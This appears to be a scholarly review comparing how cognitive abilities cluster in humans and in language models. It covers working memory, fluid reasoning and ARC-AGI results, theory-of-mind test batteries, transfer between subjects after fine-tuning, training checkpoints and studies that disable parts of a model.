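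A less interesting explanation for the reversed order is the way the tests are scored. In card sorting, the score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it takes to get five right in a row. An examinee usually has to make at least one mistake to discover that the rule has changed, so even excellent play scores about 5/6, or 0.83. The maximum score on the box search is 1. Examinees who are good at both tests will therefore tend to score higher on the box search, as people did on all of its versions. Most of the other models scored very low on the picture versions of the box search, which is enough to reverse the order.

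The study includes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks in areas such as science, programming and following instructions. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at 0.77 or higher. This result agrees with the earlier studies of general factors. Like most of those studies, the analysis did not adjust for model size or release date.

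That factor analysis excluded the three psychological tests because only ten models had taken them. Across those ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated 0.86 with the average score on 11 benchmarks (95% interval about 0.50 to 0.97). The tests as a group therefore seem to measure much the same thing as ordinary benchmarks.

The evidence that individual tests measure something distinct is weak. Picture matrices correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, as would be expected if fluid reasoning were a separate factor. But only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, and Gemini 3 Pro scored far above the others. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.65 across five models, too few to rule out a correlation of zero. Qwen3-VL, the best model on picture matrices, had no ARC-AGI-2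 score. The box search correlated 0.43 with a test of answering questions about long texts, and card sorting correlated 0.24 with a test of switching tasks, but neither correlation was significant.

### What counts as a new problem

A test of fluid reasoning needs problems that are new to the examinee. Test developers can usually assume the problems are new to people, since most adults have seen few matrix puzzles. A language model's training data may include thousands of these puzzles with their solutions, and its developer may have added many more generated by a program.

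Making new items only partly solves the problem of models having seen test items in training. Haznitrama and colleagues generated their text matrices at random, so the exact strings are unlikely to be in any model's training text. But the strings follow rules from a short list, for example that they get longer by a fixed amount or contain an even number of vowels. A model that has learned to check for such rules could solve a new item by applying a familiar procedure.

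A person who has practised matrix problems for months solves them partly through acquired skill, so the line between fluid and acquired ability is not perfectly sharp even in humans. It is much less sharp in models, which get their reasoning and their knowledge from the same training. All of a model's reasoning is therefore acquired in one sense, and it is more useful to measure how far that reasoning extends beyond the problems the model was trained on.

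Developers of leading models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers usually cannot check directly whether a high score on a "fluid" benchmark reflects reasoning or recall. This ambiguity might partly explain why the factor studies did not separate fluid reasoning from knowledge, although mislabelled tests such as HellaSwag also contributed.

Another approach is to measure learning itself. The latest version of ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the examinee in an unfamiliar situation and measures how much experience it needs.

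### ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The examinee has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Since as few as two in ten may have solved a given puzzle, the average person would not necessarily score 100%.

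*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore to discover the goal and the rules, then plan a series of moves. The games avoid language and rely only on basic concepts that nearly everyone has.

The best models now solve almost everything in all three versions. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026:

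| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Progress has been very fast. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Given this pace, the poor results of 2025 models on picture matrices are probably also out of date and should not count as evidence that today's models cannot solve such problems.

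High scores on the grid puzzles could partly reflect training on similar puzzles. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's action counts with those of about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. It could not have done this by trying everything, so it must have worked out the rules from relatively few moves. It may have learned general methods for exploring games during training, but people also bring such methods to a new game.

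The comparison reflects memory as well as reasoning, because the model kept notes and people had nothing to write on. Some of the extra human actions may have come from forgetting, as in the box search. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that solving them does not prove general intelligence.

Performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on memory in models too. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "high", the model scored 54.8% in the first setup and 99.9% in the second. At "low", it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

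The same model therefore looks mediocre or nearly perfect at fluid reasoning depending on how much of its own thinking it can keep. This is some evidence that memory affects reasoning in at least one model. But it only loosely resembles the relation between working memory and fluid reasoning in humans, because the model in the standard setup lost a written record rather than space in a limited store.

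It also complicates comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two versions but 70 points apart on the third. They may differ in some ability that only the games require, such as exploration, or part of the gap may come from the setup.

### Whether working memory predicts reasoning across models

The human finding is about differences between people, so the corresponding test is whether models with higher working-memory scores also reason better. Very few studies have tested this, and none settles the question.

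In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) gave eight openly available models an *n*-back test of working memory, along with tests of other abilities. The *n*-back scores correlated significantly with success at interactive games, such as getting another player to guess a word without using certain clues. They did not correlate significantly with scores on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the second of which contains many reasoning problems.

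This looks like a difference between games and benchmarks, but eight models cannot establish one. The study used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order on both tests − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight models form only 28 pairs, so the order of a single pair could determine whether a correlation is significant. If there are no ties, 23 pairs in the same order give a τ of 0.64, which is significant, while 22 give 0.57, which is not.

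Hou and colleagues compared models' scores on a running-totals test with their scores on a public test of software tool use. Tool-use scores correlated with running totals at τ = 0.45 and with single-step arithmetic at τ = 0.72. The difference could be due to chance, but running totals did not predict tool use better than single-step arithmetic did. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these results give no evidence that the running-totals test measures a separate ability.

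Haznitrama and colleagues published scores that allow a more direct check, although they do not report these correlations themselves. Across their ten models, the hard text version of the box search correlates about −0.14 with picture matrices (95% interval −0.71 to 0.53). The easy picture version correlates about 0.30 with the same matrices (95% interval −0.41 to 0.78), which may be higher simply because both tests use pictures. Both intervals include zero and the human average of 0.48, so these data fit either no relation or one as strong as in people.

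Testing more models would help only if the tasks also improved. Forward digit span has no variance, and the easy text version of the box search has almost none, since nine of the ten models scored a perfect 1.000. The harder versions need to depend on updating information rather than on reading pictures or fitting an answer into 16 tokens. Researchers would also need several tasks for each ability, as Engle and colleagues had, and models of similar size.

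## Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists know fairly well how working memory relates to other human abilities, but they know much less about theory of mind. Tests of theory of mind correlate so weakly with each other among adults that it is unclear what pattern language models would have to match.

### What goes together in people

The best-known test is the false-belief task. A character puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone else moves it to a basket. To pass, the examinee, who knows about the move, must predict that the first character will look in the box. Children usually start to pass this test at about age four and pass harder tests later. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2023) cites a study in which half of children aged 6 to 7½ passed a test about hidden emotions, compared with 79% of those aged 7½ to 11½.

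Performance also correlates with language and executive function. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, cite an analysis of studies across the lifespan in which advanced theory-of-mind tests correlated 0.38 on average with language (mostly vocabulary) and 0.15 with inhibition. The link with executive function seems to fade with age. Another meta-analysis found that this link was no longer significant in adults for beliefs about other people's beliefs.

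Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of theory of mind tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults, and found little relation between the tests at any age. The adult correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

Montgomery and colleagues obtained a slightly more coherent result with 207 young adults and five measures. Most of the correlations were very weak. The strongest was between Strange Stories, in which people explain remarks such as lies and ironic comments, and a test of beliefs about beliefs. These two tests formed a factor with a third test, in which people describe moving shapes that seem to interact. The three tests are less closely related than their loadings of 0.62 to 0.69 suggest. In a one-factor model, these loadings would imply correlations of 0.42 to 0.46, but Montgomery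 and colleagues call the actual correlations small. Principal component analysis can produce loadings this high when three tests correlate only about 0.15.

Correlations between theory of mind tests are weak partly because the tests are unreliable. Yeung and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used 75 different measures, and corrected the correlations among the eight most popular tests for measurement noise. For example, a test of understanding hints and a test based on picture stories have average reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.65, so their correlation of 0.15 rises to 0.25. But the correction raised only three correlations above 0.19, the review's threshold for a meaningful relation. Many adults also score near the maximum, which restricts the range of scores and weakens the correlations further.

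Another possibility is that some of the tests measure something other than theory of mind. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, a review by Quesque and Rossetti, argues that most of the classic tests do not require representing another person's mental state. One popular test asks people to choose a word for the expression in a photographed pair of eyes, which may require only recognising emotions. Montgomery and colleagues' data give this argument some support, because the two tests with the strongest correlation both meet Quesque and Rossetti's criteria. That correlation also remained after adjusting for vocabulary and executive function.

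Theory of mind may be more coherent in children. Yeung and colleagues report that factor analyses have found a single ability in early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence, though nobody had yet done similar work with adults. However, mixing ages in a sample of children can create correlations, just as mixing model sizes can.

Theory of mind may not be a single construct in adults, so if language models' scores on many theory-of-mind tests did not cluster, that alone would not show that the human construct fails to carry over. Scores that formed one tight cluster would be a difference from adults.

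### Uneven scores

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely known comparison of people and language models on a whole battery of theory of mind tests. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on tests of false belief, irony, faux pas, hints and Strange Stories. The people and the models all did extremely well on false belief. GPT-4 beat people at irony but did badly at faux pas, which requires noticing that a speaker has unknowingly said something hurtful. LLaMA2-70B scored below people at irony but at least as well as them at faux pas.

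The faux pas scores were misleading, so this reversal may not mean that the two abilities belong to different constructs. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B tended to say the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story, which was the correct answer on the faux pas test. The GPT models tended not to commit to any conclusion. The test therefore partly measured response bias, and three models are also too few to estimate a correlation.

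Newer models score much higher but still unevenly. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 46 kinds of multiple-choice task. The best models, including GPT-5.1, got more than 80% right overall. Most models scored 80 to 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language, but the median score was about 20% on questions about what another person can perceive. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these models were probably making a systematic mistake, such as answering from the wrong viewpoint.

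Differences can be just as large within a category. Models averaged about 95% on one test of desires and about 60% on another, which asks about a person whose tastes differ from one's own. Because these are averages, the same models could still rank highest on both the easy and the hard questions.

Tong and colleagues also found that average scores on the older kinds of questions were mostly 90 to 100%. For many models, as for adults, these tests now leave little variation in scores to correlate. Some newer tests are still difficult for models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a 2026 forum post, reports a rerun of part of a benchmark about who knows what in a group conversation. Recent models had improved substantially since 2023 but still did worse than people.

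### Whether the tests correlate across models

In 2022, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* proposed giving a battery of these tests to both people and models, to see whether the tests correlate in either group. Two studies from 2026 come close to doing this for models.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Average scores on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.68.

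The correlation of 0.68 is far stronger than the usual correlation between theory-of-mind tests in adults, partly because averaging over many question sets removes noise, but it is no stronger than the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. Differences between models in size or general capability could produce most of it. If both averages correlated 0.80 with general capability, the partial correlation between them would be (0.68 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.11. If both correlated 0.70 with it, the partial correlation would be 0.37.

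Tsvilodub and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type of training and one other score. Predictions were clearly better when that score was for theory of mind than when it was for language ability, as measured by tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. So the relation between pragmatics and theory of mind probably reflects more than these language skills. It may still reflect general reasoning, since the comparison included no score for mathematics or logic. The pragmatics and theory of mind questions also overlap in content, because the researchers count understanding non-literal communication as one of seven aspects of theory of mind.

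They also found that models' average scores did not differ between theory of mind and pragmatics, and took this as support for a shared ability. The support is weak because the estimate was very uncertain and because one can't tell from equal averages whether the same models do well on both.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether theory of mind is separate from other abilities. It gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups. The social group had two tasks, false belief and recursive mindreading, which involves up to seven layers of thoughts about thoughts. The groups did not meet Campbell and Fiske's requirement, because the average correlation between tasks from the same group was 0.02 lower than between tasks from different groups (95% interval from 0.09 lower to 0.07 higher).

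The researchers also tried to predict the scores of model families left out of the analysis. Using a model's scores on the other tasks in a group as well as its general score reduced the prediction error by 3%, which was not significant, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Simulations suggested that clusters as strong as those in one human sample would usually have beaten the random groupings.

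This is reasonable evidence against the five groups as a whole, but weak evidence about theory of mind in particular. The 13 tasks form 78 pairs, but only 11 pairs are within a group, and only one of those is the social pair. The false-belief task also had a ceiling problem, because between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

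Both studies fit the pattern in ordinary benchmarks, where a general factor dominates and is closely related to model size. In *CogBattery*, the first component explained 39% of the variance across the 13 tasks and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found across 41 models that accuracy on false-belief stories rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. None of these results shows a theory-of-mind factor beyond general capability.

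### Language and control tasks

Montgomery and colleagues found that, in adults, a composite of their three related theory of mind tests correlated weakly with vocabulary (0.28) and working memory (0.14), and not significantly with inhibition.

*CogBattery* allows a rough comparison between models and people. It includes the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word, and a working-memory task that combines sums with remembering letters. A separate group of adults had taken versions of both, along with a false-belief task. Neither task's correlation with false-belief performance differed reliably between models and people. However, the estimates were imprecise and models and people took different versions of the tasks, so this result is not evidence that the correlations match.

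The best evidence on language comes from small changes in wording. Trott and colleagues used 192 short stories that ended either "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". They compared the probabilities models gave to the two locations with the answers of 613 people. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after "thinks" than after "looks for", even when John had watched the book being moved. This effect in people was well within the range for models. But whether John had seen the move affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

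So wording affects models' answers much as it affects people's, but the character's knowledge affects models' answers less than it affects people's. These results come from comparing items rather than models, so they don't show that models with better language skills do better on theory of mind, as people with larger vocabularies tend to.

### Altered tasks and matched controls

In a 2023 paper, the psychologist Tomer Ullman took false-belief stories that GPT-3.5 could solve and changed a detail that should reverse the answer. In one story, a character sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character could not see inside.

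A theory-of-mind score is supposed to depend on working out what a character believes. If a model gives the same answer after the story is altered to change that belief, something else probably produced the answer, perhaps memory of similar stories. Scores on the original and altered stories can still correlate across models, however. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90% on the original stories and 30, 40, 50 and 60% on the altered ones. Every model drops by 30 points, but the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. The drop casts doubt on what the scores mean, but the rank correlation would weaken only if the models' ranking changed.

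The usual reply is that altered tasks add other difficulties. The transparent-bag task, for example, requires knowing that people can see through clear plastic, which is a fact about materials rather than minds. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) raises the general concern that harder items may end up testing general reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes supporting evidence that stating the physical implications outright removes many of the errors on Ullman's tasks. This is a good reply, but a hint can give away too much. Telling a model that the character can see the popcorn leaves very little to infer about the character's belief.

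A matched control would separate difficulty with transparency from difficulty with beliefs. Neuroscientists compare false-belief stories with stories about an outdated photograph, which also misrepresents the world but has no mind. For the transparent bag, one could ask what a camera in front of it would record. A model that also fails this question has trouble with transparency, while one that fails only the question about the character has a problem more specific to beliefs.

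*CogBattery* tests recursive mindreading with both mental-state questions and control questions at each level. Models did better on the mental-state questions at some levels and on the control questions at others, so mental states do not seem to pose a special difficulty on these tasks.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) added factual questions as controls to the 192 stories that Trott and colleagues used, such as where the object was at the end and who had moved it. Models generally did better on these than on false belief questions, so understanding the plot was not enough to answer the latter. The strongest model tested, Olmo 2 13B, was above chance on false beliefs when the last sentence contained a verb like "thinks", but below chance when it did not.

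Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. Olmo 2 13B was more likely to give the old location for this character when the other character had a false belief. The model seems to have detected that someone was mistaken without reliably tracking who. This failure is more informative than the one with the transparent bag because the question adds no new facts about the physical world.

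Such failures may become rarer without any change specific to theory of mind. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links robustness on these tasks to reasoning, and a model that checks its work at length should also make fewer mistakes on altered problems in other subjects. To distinguish better theory of mind from better general reasoning, researchers would need to test whether scores on altered belief questions correlate more with each other than with scores on equally altered questions about cameras and photographs.

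Coherence can also be tested within one model. Suppose a model predicts that someone who wants tea will go to the kitchen 90% of the time, and someone who wants a book will go there 10% of the time. If both desires are equally common, there is a 90% chance that a person walking to the kitchen wants tea. A model that answers 50% contradicts its own predictions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) made such comparisons in two settings and found that GPT-4o's inferences about mental states did not match its predictions of actions closely enough to count as consistent.

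The paper concludes that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is too strong, because agreement can be substantial without being near-perfect. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so newer models may perform differently. The test is a useful addition because it doesn't require a population of models or a strong correlation between human tests. People would need to take it too, since their predictions and inferences may not agree perfectly either.

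## What changes together when a single model is trained or damaged

Most of the correlations so far describe between-model structure, which is how abilities go together across different models. Within-model structure is how abilities change together when something alters a single model, and it can be the opposite.

Suppose a developer trains models of three sizes, and makes three versions of each by varying how much computer code and how much history the training text contains. Their scores on tests of programming and history are:

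| Size | More code | Equal mix | More history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 | 20 and 40 |
| Medium | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 |
| Large | 80 and 60 | 70 and 70 | 60 and 80 |

Across all nine versions, the two scores correlate at 0.60 because larger models are better at both programming and history. Within each size, the correlation is −1 because a model loses a point in history for every point it gains in programming. Training a model on more code would therefore lower its history score, though someone who knew only the 0.60 correlation might expect the score to rise. Krakauer's comparison of successive periods has the same limitation, because each period contained different models.

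### Differences between people and changes within them

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this argument about people in 2004. Borsboom and Haslbeck explain in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that results about differences between people rarely transfer to changes within a person. The two would match only if abilities varied together in the same way in everyone and that pattern stayed the same over time.

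Latent factors have the same limitation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor can cause differences between people without that causal relation applying to any individual. General ability might explain why one person outscores another, for example, even if it plays no part in how either of them solves a problem. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause of this kind must also act within individuals. Borsboom credits him in *What is causal about individual differences?* with spelling out the strong assumptions behind these models.

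Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, compared how task scores correlate across people with how they correlate within each person over time. On about 100 days each, 101 young adults did nine tasks of working memory, episodic memory (recalling lists and positions) and perceptual speed. One index, with a maximum of 3, measures how evenly all nine tasks contribute to the largest common factor. It was 2.93 across people but 2.08 within people, and the within-person value fell to 1.06 when gradual improvement from practice was removed.

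They also tried to predict a person's score on one task on a given day from that day's other eight scores. With practice effects removed, predictions based on correlations calculated across people were, on almost every task, no better than assuming the person's own average. These results show that *g* is a poor guide to which of a person's scores will rise together. They don't show how the brain organises abilities either, because daily ups and downs are small and partly reflect sleep or motivation.

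Training on a working-memory task has no sizable effect on measures of intelligence, even though working memory and intelligence correlate strongly across people. Practice may even weaken the correlation. In the study by Schmiedek and colleagues, working memory correlated 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning before 100 days of practice and 0.50 to 0.68 afterwards, perhaps because people had learned tricks specific to the tasks. Brain damage can separate abilities more sharply. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas, who have severe difficulty with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and understand other people's beliefs.

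### Training a model on one subject

The equivalent experiment on a language model is to train it further on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using two methods to train one base model, Qwen3-14B, on 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that reach the right answer more likely.

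| Average of four tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper gives 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Mathematics therefore traded off against the simpler tasks under supervised fine-tuning and improved along with them under reinforcement learning. Programming, one of the other reasoning tests, followed the same pattern, falling from 29.7% to 21.9% with supervised fine-tuning and rising to 40.6% with reinforcement learning. So whether programming improves with mathematics depends on how the model learns mathematics, as well as on how the two abilities are related.

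Nearly all of the supervised model's gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. Without that test, the average rose from 36.6% to 37.5% with supervised fine-tuning and to 46.2% with reinforcement learning.

The supervised model may still have the abilities it seemed to lose on simple tasks. It scored 2.3% on a yes-or-no test of spotting made-up content, far below chance, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. When asked for a resignation email, it produced many problem-solving words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Imitating another model's solutions seems to have changed how it wrote in general. Reinforcement learning works on text the model already tends to produce, and Huan and colleagues found that it shifted the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did.

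They saw the same difference between the two methods among more than 20 existing models, although those models also differed in size and training data. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also attributes transfer to the reinforcement stage of training rather than the imitation stage, but that transfer was only from one kind of mathematics to other mathematics tests.

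Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning throughout and varied the subject. They trained copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were all of one type, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. These are the gains in percentage points:

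| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics by 24.2 points, almost as much as mathematics training did, but improved puzzles by only 3.4. CHC theory would suggest a different grouping, because logic problems and puzzles both look like fluid reasoning.

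The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from stories about liars. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, and that almost any reinforcement learning brings this out. The model could also have raised its science score just by learning to finish its answers, without getting any better at science. It started at about 10% on a test with four answer options, where guessing gives 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still below chance.

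The order of training also matters. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% on the science test. When trained on the same problems in the opposite order, it scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. No single correlation between mathematics and science could describe both results.

Other experiments give conflicting results about which subjects help each other. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles by 13.35% but lowered it on programming by 3.23%, and that training on programming lowered performance on mathematics by 3.31%. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly improved performance on programming.

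The abilities that improve together in these experiments are not reliably the ones that theories of human ability group together. This is only weak evidence that models differ from people, because training gains in people don't follow those groupings either. If practising working memory doesn't improve people's reasoning, we can't expect practice on logic to improve a model's performance on puzzles just because both are classed as fluid reasoning. A fair comparison would require people to train on the same problems.

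These experiments also can't distinguish a new ability from better use of an old one. A useful control would be to reward a model only for giving complete answers in the right format, then subtract the resulting gains from those in the main experiment. Without this control, it is hard to tell whether one skill helped another to develop, as mutualism proposes, or whether both scores rose because the model stopped losing marks for incomplete or badly formatted answers.

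### The order in which skills appear

Some developers publish the checkpoints they saved during a model's original training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine models' performance on 91 small tasks, using about 20 checkpoints from each model. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38 combined simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

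The researchers recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on words and finding facts in a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. Models usually reached the fixed accuracy on a combined task after reaching it on the component tasks.

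This loosely resembles human learning, but the study had no data from children, and any learner would probably master the parts of a task before the whole. The similar order also disappeared when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score instead of a fixed value.

Suppose a model improves steadily on two tasks over the same period, ending at 100% on one and 85% on the other. It reaches 80% accuracy on the first task after 80% of the training and on the second after 94%, but it reaches 80% of its best score on both at the same time. The fixed threshold makes the harder task look like a later skill, although the two developed together. The shared order may therefore largely reflect how difficult the tasks are.

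Liu and colleagues have better evidence about which skills develop together. They recorded a model's average internal activity during each task and found that tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves. They used this similarity to predict the learning curve of a combined task they had left out, explaining 68 to 84% of its variance on average, depending on the model. But many of the combined tasks share components, so some of this success is unsurprising.

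Rivière and colleagues tracked theory of mind in Olmo 2 and Pythia models through training. The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models, stayed at chance on false-belief stories whatever their size. The two larger Olmo 2 models improved, but only late in training. In the largest, accuracy on factual questions about the stories generally rose before accuracy on false beliefs. They call this order developmentally appropriate, though the model had by then processed far more language than a person meets in a lifetime.

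Late in training, the largest model suddenly got worse at true-belief stories, in which the character knows where the object is, when the last sentence contained a verb like "thinks". At the same moments, it got better at false-belief stories, in which the character is mistaken, when there was no such verb. Both changes would occur if the model simply became more inclined to name the object's original location. The decline counts against a simple improvement in theory of mind, which should not make true-belief stories harder.

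Checkpoints have two other weaknesses. First, nearly all scores rise during training. Researchers could remove this gradual trend, as Schmiedek and colleagues did, and check whether the remaining ups and downs coincide. Second, the order in which abilities appear may depend on the order of the training text, as *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns. A model that sees most of its mathematics near the end of training will learn mathematics late, regardless of which other abilities mathematics depends on.

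### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can also deliberately damage a model, much as a stroke damages a brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words. A unit is one of the numbers that make up a network's internal activity, and loosely resembles a neuron. They then disabled those units and tested each model again.

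Disabling the language units badly damaged performance on language tests in all ten models tested, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. For example, one model still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were disabled, but repeated "fool" when its language units were disabled.

The method worked less well for reasoning and theory of mind. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing false-belief stories with stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the reasoning units had the expected effect in three of ten models, and disabling the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in four.

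The language result also differs from human aphasia, because a model that can't process sentences fails every task given in words, while a person who has lost language can still do sums on paper. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), doubt that the disabled units form a language network at all. Setting a unit to zero can push the rest of the network into a state that never occurs normally. If some of the selected units usually have extreme values, zeroing them could wreck the model's output whatever their function.

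Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided most of these problems. They tested six larger models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain. Every problem had two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron mattered to the answer:

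importance ≈ (activity on one version − activity on the other) × effect of activity on the answer

The last term is how much a small rise in the neuron's activity favours the first version's answer over the second's. If the activity is 2.0 on one version and 0.5 on the other, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 in favour of the first answer, the importance is 0.3.

They then took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task and disrupted them during a different task. Instead of setting the neurons to zero, they gave them the activity they would have had on the other version of the problem. These are the average drops in accuracy:

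| Neurons important for | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Grouping the tasks by how many important neurons they shared, without using the domain labels, also nearly recovered the four domains. This is the best evidence so far that abilities inside a model follow a human grouping. The result probably doesn't just reflect shared vocabulary, because in GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, the only division was between language and everything else.

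Some of the pattern still comes from the choice of tasks. For example, arithmetic in digits and the same arithmetic in words count as different tasks, and most of the language tasks test some kind of grammatical agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that different kinds of agreement rely on many of the same units, so close overlap among those tasks is expected.

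A more important limit is that the formula assigns zero importance to any neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem, however much the model's performance depends on it. Neurons that process the question or track the instructions would often be equally active on both. The method therefore tends to leave out general-purpose neurons, and can't show that a model has none.

This may also explain why the two studies disagree about language. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to sentences in general, and losing those would affect every task. Han, Andreas and colleagues selected neurons that help the model choose between answers such as "man" and "men", and a model can do arithmetic without those neurons.

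The link between theory of mind and pragmatics also appears within individual models. Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled theory-of-mind units in 20 models and found that performance on pragmatics generally fell too, as theories about humans would predict. However, they compared this with disabling the least active units, which would do little harm in any case.

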